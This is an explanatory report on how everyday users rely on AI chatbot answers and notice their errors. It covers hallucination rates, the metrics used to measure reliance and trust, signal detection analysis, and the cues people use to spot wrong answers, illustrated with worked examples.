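# How People Rely on AI Answers and Notice Their Errors in Everyday Use

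## From an AI answer to a decision

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that writes answers to questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and search engines now place LLM-written summaries above their results. People ask these systems about a rash, a tax form, a tenancy agreement or a spreadsheet, often because they do not know the answer and cannot quickly find it themselves. Some of the answers are wrong, and a growing body of research on reliance examines what happens then. Reliance means letting the AI's output determine one's own answer or action.

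An LLM is trained to predict how a passage of text continues. It writes a reply piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the question and the reply so far. Many chatbots can also search the web and use the results in their replies. The same process produces both true and false sentences, so a wrong answer tends to be as grammatical, detailed and assured in tone as a right one.

Cleaner training text would not stop models from making errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, contains a proof that the usual statistical training produces a model that makes errors even if the training text has none. A model could avoid errors by answering everything with "I don't know" or by only reciting an error-free text, but neither model would be of much use. The proof compares writing an answer with the easier job of judging whether a proposed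 answer is valid. A model that wrote only valid answers would in effect have done the easier job for every answer it might have written, so where validity is hard to learn, the model will write wrong answers too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) points to another cause in how developers grade their models. A test that gives a point for a right answer and deducts nothing for a wrong one rewards models for attempting every question.

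### The steps between question and outcome

Suppose a traveller can no longer make a train trip and asks a chatbot whether the operator will refund the ticket. The chatbot replies that the operator gives refunds, minus a small fee, up to the day before departure. That is true of flexible tickets, but the traveller has a cheap advance ticket, which the operator doesn't refund.

The first chance to stop the error comes before the chatbot answers. If the traveller had named the fare, or the chatbot had asked which one it was, the reply might have been right. The next chance comes when the traveller reads the answer. The fourth sentence might say that some advance fares are excluded, but a traveller who stops reading at "yes" would miss it.

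The traveller then judges the answer. Someone who remembers losing money on a cheap ticket may hesitate, while someone who has only bought flexible tickets will find the rule familiar and accept it. Neither knows this operator's rules, so both have to go by how the answer sounds and what they think of chatbots in general.

Some travellers check the answer by reading the operator's conditions, ringing the station or asking a second chatbot. Checking helps only if it leads them to the right information. The operator's website may have a separate page for each fare, so a traveller can read the wrong one, and the second chatbot may make the same mistake as the first. Other travellers doubt the answer but follow it anyway, because the fare was small and the website is slow. Those who reject the answer still don't know whether a refund is due.

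The traveller who wrongly believes a ticket is refundable is harmed only if they cancel the booking, not if the meeting moves and the trip goes ahead after all. If they do cancel, they will discover the mistake when the operator rejects their refund claim. Had the chatbot instead said that a refundable ticket was non-refundable, the traveller would have thrown it away without applying for a refund and never learned of the mistake. People are least likely to discover errors that lead them to do nothing, so they probably undercount the mistakes AI makes.

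These steps need to be measured separately because their results can differ widely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hundred travellers receive the wrong answer about the advance ticket.

- Thirty doubt it on reading it.
- Twenty-five look it up: fifteen of the doubters, and ten people who believe the answer but always check before spending money.
- Twenty of those twenty-five find the right rule. The other five land on the page for a different fare and come away reassured.
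- Five doubters reject the answer without checking. That makes 25 who reject it and 75 who accept it.
- Fifteen of the 75 end up travelling, and 60 cancel and lose their money.

Four studies of these same hundred people would each report a different figure. A study that asked "does this look right to you?" would report that 30% detected the error. One that used browser logs would report that 25% verified the answer, one that recorded final beliefs would report that 75% accepted it, and one that counted lost fares would report that 60% were harmed. One figure can't substitute for another, because ten people checked the answer without doubting it, and fifteen had doubts but didn't check.

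### Non-expert users, ground truth and kinds of error

A non-expert user is someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the answer to a particular question unaided. A lawyer is a non-expert user when asking about a drug interaction but not when asking about a limitation period. A ticket clerk would have recognized at once that the refund answer was wrong. Education and profession are therefore poor guides to who counts as a non-expert in a given study, so the researcher has to find out what participants know about the study's questions.

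Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the AI and the user. For the traveller, it is the conditions the operator attached to that fare on the day of purchase. Some questions get a ground truth only later, such as whether a lump was harmless, and some arguably never get one, such as whether to take the job in another city. Without a ground truth, a researcher can record that somebody followed the AI's advice but cannot tell whether they were right to.

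Chatbots make several kinds of error, and any of them can occur in an answer to the refund question. The chatbot may state something false, such as a fee that does not exist. It may invent a source, such as a numbered clause that is not in the operator's conditions. People commonly call both "hallucinations", though researchers dispute the word. It may give the general rule correctly but omit the exception for advance fares. It may give last year's rule. Or it may correctly answer a question the user did not mean to ask, as happened to the traveller above.

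It matters which kind of error an answer contains, because different checks catch different kinds. A user who looks for an invented clause won't find it. An outdated rule can still seem correct when checked, since an old web page may confirm it. An omission gives the user nothing to look up, because every sentence in the answer is true, and they would notice the gap only if they already knew that advance fares are special. The answer to a misunderstood question can also be true, so the traveller could confirm it word for word on the operator's page for flexible fares and still lose the money.

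### Use and error rates in late 2026

By early December 2026, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, up from 900 million in February, and over 100 million of them paid for it. These are OpenAI's own figures, reported by the Chinese news site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If each user asked one question a week and one reply in a hundred was wrong, ChatGPT would give about 12 million wrong answers a week.

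The best recent evidence on what people ask chatbots about is a survey from Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 49% use chatbots, about half of them daily. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, put the 2024 figure at 33%, but Pew has since changed the wording of its question, so the size of the rise is uncertain. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. A quarter or fewer use them for medical advice, or for diet and fitness information, while 13% use them for news and about one in ten for emotional support. These categories are broad, and "searching for information" could include both the refund question and a question about a pension.

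Sixty-six percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and older. Experiments that recruit students therefore draw on the age group that uses chatbots most. A majority of non-users give possible inaccuracy as a reason for not using chatbots, so studies of users may miss some of the people most wary of wrong answers.

More people read AI answers than use chatbots. Six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another one in ten were not sure whether they had. Some of those who were unsure may have accepted an AI's answer without deciding to ask for one.

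The share of AI answers that are wrong depends on the model, the question and whether the chatbot searches the web first. The most current comparison of models comes from a test of factual recall that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced and Artificial Analysis now runs on each new model. The questions cover health, law, business, software, science and the humanities. The model cannot use search tools and may decline to answer.

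The test produces a number the firm calls the hallucination rate, which varies widely among leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

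It would be natural to read 59% as meaning that more than half of what GPT-6.2 Astra says is false. It means nothing of the kind. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, which leaves 42 out of every hundred. Its rate of 11% therefore means between four and five wrong answers per hundred questions.

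The same calculation works for other models because the firm also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table gives approximate results per hundred questions, and one row does not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
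| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right and has fewer left to fail on. Gemini 4 Argon hardly ever gives a misleading answer, but it gives no full answer to half the questions. It is not obvious which of these models serves a non-expert better. A refusal sends the traveller to the operator's website, while a wrong answer may lead them to cancel their booking. But a person who gets a refusal every second time may well switch to a chatbot that always answers.

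The tendency to guess also changes between versions of one company's models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop in the guessing rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, on an earlier edition of the test. On the current edition, the rate then rose from 50% to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. A user who had learned how much to trust one version could not safely trust the next to the same degree.

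None of these figures is the base rate of error, the share of all the answers a user receives in ordinary use that are wrong. The test questions are hard, and the firm removed those that had become too easy. Several of the results, including those for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, come from the highest effort setting, which free users may not get. The traveller's chatbot could also have searched the web.

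An older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, comes closer to everyday conditions. It covers models that the company offered in 2025, with web browsing switched on. At least one major incorrect claim appeared in 4.8% of all responses from gpt-5-thinking, 11.6% from gpt-5-main, 20.6% from GPT-4o and 22.0% from o3. Several generations of models have followed, so these rates are out of date. The average number of correct claims per response ranged from about six to eight, so a user who received a faulty response would typically have had to pick out a false statement from among several true ones.

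## What reliance is and how it is measured

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody accepts it. An error rate does not show how often that happens, so studies of reliance try to measure it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance strictly as behaviour, "neither a feeling nor an attitude", so researchers can observe it directly.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones because one can tell them apart. Many studies leave out the requirement that people can tell them apart. Without that requirement, a traveller who believes everything a chatbot writes would be relying appropriately on any day the chatbot made no mistakes.

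Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. A person who trusts an AI expects it to help when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it seems the best option. A customer may also trust the adviser in general but decide that one recommendation is wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

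People can use a chatbot without relying on it. The 49% of US adults who told Pew that they use chatbots include people who read an answer and then ignore it. People can also agree with a chatbot without relying on it, because agreement means only that the person and the AI give the same answer. If a chatbot tells a traveller that advance tickets are non-refundable, and the traveller already knew this, the two agree, but the traveller would have given the same answer without the chatbot.

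### Answering twice

To separate reliance from agreement, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the AI. Most use the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on how people take advice from one another. The participant, or "judge", answers a question alone, sees an "advisor's" answer, and then answers again. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the design and dates the surge of studies with an AI as advisor to around 2020.

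In a typical experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants classified each of 16 reviews, saw the AI's answer, and then classified the review again. The researchers knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written them, and they chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

The simplest measure from such an experiment is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the participant changes to the AI's answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, leave out cases where the first answer already matched the advice, since these do not clearly show reliance. For questions with a numerical answer, researchers use the weight of advice:

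weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If someone guesses that a boiler repair will cost £200, reads £300 in the chatbot's reply and settles on £250, they have moved halfway to the chatbot's figure, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

Neither the switch rate nor the weight of advice depends on whether the advice was right. Final accuracy, the share of second answers that are right, does depend on it, but it does not show which advice the participant took and which they turned down. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios that do. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and gives the share in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice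 was wrong, and gives the share in which the person stays with their own answer. In symbols:

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ ÷ Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ ÷ Σ IAᵢ

The sums run over all questions i. CAᵢ is 1 if the first answer was wrong and the advice right, and CAIRᵢ is 1 if the person also switched in that case. IAᵢ is 1 if the first answer was right and the advice wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if the person also stayed in that case. Otherwise, these quantities are 0. Someone with perfect judgement would score 1 on both ratios. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same formulae to lay people choosing between a common cold, influenza and dengue.

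### A hundred questions

Suppose Ruth answers 100 yes-or-no questions and would get 60 right on her own. The AI gets 80 right. Tom knows exactly as much as Ruth, but he accepts all of the AI's answers. Neither changes an answer that the AI has confirmed.

| Before the second answer | Questions | Ruth's right final answers | Tom's right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
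| Only the AI right | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither right | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 80 |

Ruth switches in 24 of the 32 cases where only the AI was right, so her RAIR is 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75. She stays in 3 of the 12 cases where only she was right, so her RSR is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25. Tom's RAIR is 1 and his RSR is 0. Both do better than they would have alone, and Tom does better than Ruth.

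### Does the higher score show better reliance?

There is a good case that it does not. Ruth switched to the AI's answer in 75% of the disagreements where it was right and in 9 of the 12 where it was wrong, which is also 75%. She may have weighed each answer carefully, but she could not tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and Tom did not try to. When the two ratios add up to 1, the person switches to wrong advice as often as to right advice.

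Tom's five extra points therefore come from accepting more. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that if a person cannot tell right advice from wrong, and the AI is right more than half the time, the person's expected accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of advice they accept. Under those conditions, an explanation or design change that only makes people more compliant will raise their scores. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how studies measure reliance, that users who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying with it. Tom also has no protection if the AI gets worse. If it were right on only 50 of the questions, he would score 50, ten fewer than he would alone.

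The opposite answer is that Tom can do no better than accept everything if he has no way of spotting the AI's mistakes, because he knows it is right more often than he is. Schemmer and colleagues cite an older example from automation research, in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a human is right 50% of the time. The researchers who devised the example thought it appropriate always to rely on the machine. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the AI was a sensible choice beforehand. Tom fails on 20 questions by the first standard and on none by the second.

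*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition leads to contradictions, and Ruth's results contain one. She scored lower than the AI did alone, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But she wrongly accepted nine answers and wrongly rejected eight, which suggests that she relied on it slightly too much.

To get round this, Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree. Ruth's is 33 ÷ 44, or 75%. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the lost score into a part due to the wrong level of reliance and a part due to relying in the wrong cases. The result for Ruth depends entirely on what she could have known:

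- If nothing in the questions or the answers gave any clue to which was right, the ideal decision-maker would always follow the AI and score 80. Ruth's whole loss of 5 points would then come from relying too little.
- If there were clues enough to settle every case, the ideal decision-maker would score 92. Someone who switched 33 times, as Ruth did, could have scored 91. She would have lost 1 point by switching once too often and 16 by switching on the wrong questions.

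So the higher score does show which policy is better for someone without clues, but it is not evidence that Tom would notice a wrong answer. Non-expert users often lack clues, so Tom's policy of accepting everything is more defensible than it sounds, at least when a mistake would do little harm and the AI is the better judge. It is hard to know when the AI is the better judge, though, because error rates differ widely between models and versions.

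Schemmer and colleagues themselves set a stricter standard. They count reliance as appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone, so neither 75 nor 80 qualifies. Ruth would need

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

where IA is now the number of questions on which only she was right, and CA the number on which only the AI was. The left side gives the 3 answers she rescued from bad advice, and the right side gives the 8 pieces of good advice she turned down.

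Their hotel-review results show why the two ratios should be read together. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%, meaning they switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice, but the participants hardly distinguished it from right advice and mostly kept their first answer. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. That looks like slightly better discernment, though the rise in RAIR was only just significant and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

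A single reliance score can hide whether people are better at telling right advice from wrong or just more willing to accept advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports one overall share for appropriate reliance, which rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons when explanations accompanied the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the gain should not be read as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Psychologists have long distinguished between sensitivity, the ability to tell right from wrong, and criterion, the readiness to accept.

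### How closely trust follows reliance

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on trust. In its first study, 60 laypeople answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and level of confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

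Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the disagreements by the participant's latest trust rating and calculated a switch rate for each rating. The correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the AI, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Trust correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78 and with under-reliance at −0.74 to −0.90.

Trust and reliance look almost the same in these figures partly because the data are grouped. Averaging over everyone who gave the same rating smooths out the differences between people and between questions, so a correlation of 0.9 across eleven ratings doesn't mean that one can predict what a particular person will do with a particular answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' self-reported reliance with how often they followed the advice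 and found a correlation of 0.425, which means that self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who drew on the AI's explanations reported more reliance, while those who drew on the underlying evidence reported less.

Over-reliance was highest at trust ratings of 9 and 10, and under-reliance was highest at ratings below 5. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Schemmer and colleagues found the same pattern with hotel reviews, where greater trust went with higher relative AI reliance (RAIR) and lower relative self-reliance (RSR).

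In both studies, higher trust was associated with accepting more advice, whether right or wrong. Whether that helps depends on how good the advice is, so the results don't show that moderate trust is best. Srinivasan and Thomason concede that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user. They also didn't assign people to trust more or less, so differences between people may explain part of the relationship. For example, someone who knows little about science may both trust the AI more and have less reason to keep a first answer. Their participants also learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, while someone asking about a refund may not find out for weeks, if ever.

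Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust from records of their sessions. They tested five methods, using information such as the AI's recent accuracy and the confidence it had shown. On sessions not used to develop the methods, the best one's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Researchers still have to ask people about their trust, and measure reliance by observing what they do.

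### What the studies count

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance through behaviour. Their search returned 729 results, and they kept 22 studies, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, and only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Eight reported the switch rate, and eight reported the agreement rate, which is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Twenty also used questionnaires, most often about confidence or trust.

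The studies also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Ten take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which accepting any wrong answer is over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing it. Ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and leave such cases out. The remaining two ask whether the AI's influence improved or worsened the decision, and label the same cases "detrimental reliance". The denominators vary as well. The formula in the review's appendix divides by all disagreements, while Srinivasan and Thomason divide only by the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. Applied to Ruth, the methods give very different figures:

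| Method | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all disagreements (Raees and Papangelis) | 9 of 44 = 20% | 8 of 44 = 18% |
| Share of disagreements with wrong or right advice (Srinivasan and Thomason) | 9 of 12 = 75% | 8 of 32 = 25% |
| Share of all wrong or right advice, ignoring first answers | 17 of 20 = 85% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

Ruth's behaviour is the same in every row, yet a reader who found 20% in one study and 85% in another could easily conclude that the second group was far more gullible. Even the weight of advice can be misreported, because the same appendix prints the fraction upside down. This would turn the 0.5 in the boiler example into 2 and leave the measure undefined for a person who ignored the advice.

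Besides using different formulae, the 22 studies set different tasks, including solving mazes, classifying birds, estimating whether a defendant will reoffend and spotting fake reviews. Seven studies used a simulated AI. Twenty recruited novices, usually crowd workers, and almost half set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew. Raees and Papangelis count seven positive results, five negative ones and six with no clear effect among the interventions meant to improve reliance. It is hard to conclude much from this tally because the studies define improvement in so many ways.

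The preference for novice participants is less of a drawback for questions about ordinary users than Raees and Papangelis suggest, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. The design of the tasks is a bigger problem, because nearly all of them have a fixed set of answers, one of which is right, and 20 of the 22 studies asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice.

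### When there is no first answer

The traveller asked about the refund because they had no answer of their own. An experimenter could make them guess first, but a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time by luck, and sticking to a lucky guess would raise the traveller's RSR.

Requiring people to give their own answer first also changes what they do next. Schemmer and colleagues warn that someone who has already worked on a question may be less inclined to over-rely on the AI, and may cling to their first answer. They suspect this lowered the RAIR in their own experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues analysed decisions without a first answer for similar reasons, and because many real decisions do not include one.

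But a study that doesn't record people's first answers, before they see the AI's, again can't separate reliance from agreement. If Ruth had seen the AI's answers from the start and given the same final answers, she would have accepted 72 of 80 right answers (90%) and 17 of 20 wrong ones (85%). That difference would make her seem slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones, though all of it comes from questions on which the AI agreed with what she already thought.

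One remedy is to have a separate group answer without the AI. If that group got 60 right and people with the AI got 75, the AI would have added a net 15 right answers. But researchers could not tell from this comparison that Ruth gained 24 and lost 9. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest estimating each person's likely first answer from how others answered alone, though they accept that this too is only an approximation.

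Chatbots make reliance harder to measure in ways that recording a person's own first answer would not fix. Ibrahim and colleagues found few studies of reliance on LLMs, and most of these asked people to judge whether single factual statements were true. In ordinary use, people may not accept or reject an answer at any particular moment. They ask, read, rephrase and ask again, and an early reply can shape their later questions. A reply may also be partly right, so someone might accept the general rule about refunds but doubt the fee. Some questions have no correct answer to score people against.

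Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. For writing tasks, researchers can measure how much of the chatbot's text survives in the final version. In long conversations, they can track how much the person adopts from the chatbot at each turn. They can also record whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, and they can deliberately plant errors to compare how often people rely on an answer with how often it is right. Counting words works for an essay but would miss the traveller's reliance, because cancelling a booking involves no copying.

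The most ambitious proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome, if necessary days or weeks later. People who relied on the chatbot would count as over-relying if they failed to reach their goal, and as relying appropriately if they succeeded. This method works without a first answer, and sometimes without a ground truth, but luck can affect the result. For example, a traveller who believed the wrong refund rule would count as having relied on the chatbot appropriately if their meeting moved so that the trip went ahead.

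## Telling wrong answers from right ones

A traveller who reads in an AI answer that an advance ticket is refundable forms some opinion of the answer before checking the operator's website or asking anyone else. That opinion depends on the answer itself and on what the traveller already knows.

To measure how well people judge AI answers, researchers need to know how often people reject right answers as well as how often they catch wrong ones. Someone who called every answer wrong would catch every error, but would be no help in deciding which answers to believe.

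### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each answer leaves the reader with some amount of doubt. Wrong answers raise more doubt on average, but some right answers sound odd and some wrong ones sound fine. The reader calls an answer wrong when their doubt passes a certain level.

Sensitivity is how well a person separates wrong answers from right ones. In the theory, it is the gap between the average doubt that wrong answers raise and the average doubt that right answers raise, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how much doubt the person needs before calling an answer wrong, measured from the midpoint between those two averages, so a person with a high criterion calls fewer answers wrong.

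Researchers calculate both from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. H is the share of wrong answers that the person calls wrong, and F is the share of right answers that the person calls wrong. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values.

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

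Suppose Helen flags 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Since z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, her results are:

sensitivity = −0.253 + 1.282 = 1.03

criterion = −½ × (−0.253 − 1.282) = 0.77

A sensitivity of 0 would mean she could not tell wrong answers from right ones. With her sensitivity of 1.03, she would pick out the wrong answer about 77% of the time if she saw a wrong and a right one side by side. Her criterion of 0.77 means she is fairly reluctant to call an answer wrong, since 0 would mean she leaned neither way.

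There are two ways for Helen to catch more errors, and they have different costs:

| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen now | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Helen, if readier to object | 70% | 30% | 1.03 | 0 |
| Helen, if better at telling them apart | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

A warning that only made Helen more suspicious would move her to the second row, where she catches more errors but also rejects three times as many right answers. Learning how train fares work might move her to the third row, at least for questions about tickets. Her present reluctance to doubt answers may be quite sensible, since rejecting right answers has drawbacks too, and when errors are rare, most of the answers she doubts will be right.

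When Ruth disagreed with the AI, she rejected a quarter of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, so the same calculation gives her a sensitivity of 0 on those questions. A study that shows people only wrong answers cannot separate good judgement from general suspicion, because either can lead people to reject a large share of them.

### The cues people use

People mostly say they recognise errors by the content of the answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany, Switzerland or Austria. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Of that group, 58% said they had recognised the errors by poor content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people in the United States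 explained why they had judged certain answers to be false. The most common reasons were claims they could not verify (71%), logical errors (58%) and a lack of common sense (58%).

People can only describe the errors they noticed. One respondent to Ryser and colleagues' survey wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Others seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. Their accounts do not show how many errors the same cues failed to reveal, or how many right answers the cues made them doubt.

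People can judge whether an answer is true most directly by using what they already know. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, and most said they could generally tell when it was wrong if they knew the subject. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A scientist asked an LLM what a diffractive optic is, and it replied that the device works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist noticed that the reply left out diffraction, the principle that gives the device its name. Readers who didn't know this would have had little reason to doubt the reply, because it sounded technical and stayed on the subject.

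Non-expert users lack this knowledge by definition, and knowing something nearby can mislead them, as with the traveller who has only bought flexible tickets.

Without direct knowledge, people can still judge whether an answer fits what they believe about the world. Nahar and colleagues tested how well this works. For each of 54 general questions, they had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write a true answer, a slightly false one and a very false one. In one set, the true answer gave a colour as white, the slightly false one changed it to pale violet, and the very false one changed it to neon green and added that space agencies kept this secret. Each participant rated 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning "unsure". The researchers counted a false answer as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

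Participants who saw no warning detected 48% of the very false answers but only 25% of the slightly false ones, less than the 40% that random ratings would have detected. They still responded to the difference between slightly false and true answers, rating them 3.29 and 3.98 on average. Low detection of this kind therefore partly reflects a high threshold for calling an answer inaccurate, as well as poor sensitivity to errors.

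The false answers in that experiment may also have been easier to spot than ordinary chatbot errors, because GPT-3.5 wrote them on request and used words such as "surprisingly" in some of them. The wrong refund rule contains no such words, and it is true of many tickets, so people would be more likely to find it plausible.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes errors that went unnoticed in plausible answers. Three members of the research team assessed replies from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each reply. One prompt concerned a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Google's Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, but then listed changes as though there had been one. None of the assessors reported this, although they were academics who study communication technology and knew the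 purpose of the exercise.

The researchers conclude that errors are harder to recognise in more fluent and plausible answers. That may well be right, but the study cannot establish it, because it had only three assessors and did not compare plausible and implausible versions of the same answer. The American experiment provides better evidence for the effect of plausibility because it compared slightly false answers with very false ones.

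Readers can recognize that an answer contains an error when it contradicts itself, even if they know nothing about the subject, but they have to read carefully to notice. Oliveira and colleagues asked for a plan for a mid-May trip to Japan that would include the cherry blossom. The chatbot Le Chat suggested three blossom festivals that fell outside those dates, and mentioned only near the end that most of the blossom would be over by then. The study's assessors rarely reported misplaced information of this sort and tended to treat extra detail as a merit.

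The lack of contradictions in an AI's answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. In work by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, an LLM had to explain "BVI noise". BVI stands for "blade vortex interaction", a source of noise in rotors. The LLM expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave an explanation consistent with that mistake.

Fluency is an even weaker cue, because an LLM produces true and false sentences by the same process. One person interviewed by Gaba and colleagues sometimes suspected an error because "that was a weird way to say it". Odd phrasing may occasionally accompany an error, but a reader who relies on it will miss most smoothly written errors.

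Longer answers can make people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The assessors in *Plausibility as Failure* also gave credit for long answers and for the number of references, often regardless of whether the references were relevant or even existed. One assessor marked down a reply for being "too brief", although the researchers considered it clear and complete.

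### Confident wording

The wording of an answer could be a more useful cue, because LLMs have some information about their own reliability. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can see the probability it assigns to each option, and answers with a high probability tend to be right more often. Users normally see only the text, so Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches them.

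The experiments involved 301 people in the United States and three older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some questions were trivia, and others came from a test with material up to professional level that most participants could not have answered alone. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

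In the first experiment, 122 participants saw explanations as the models normally wrote them and overestimated how often the models were right. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the models' confidence and the participants' confidence the calibration gap, and the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap. In signal detection terms, overestimating accuracy is close to having a high criterion, while poor discrimination means low sensitivity.

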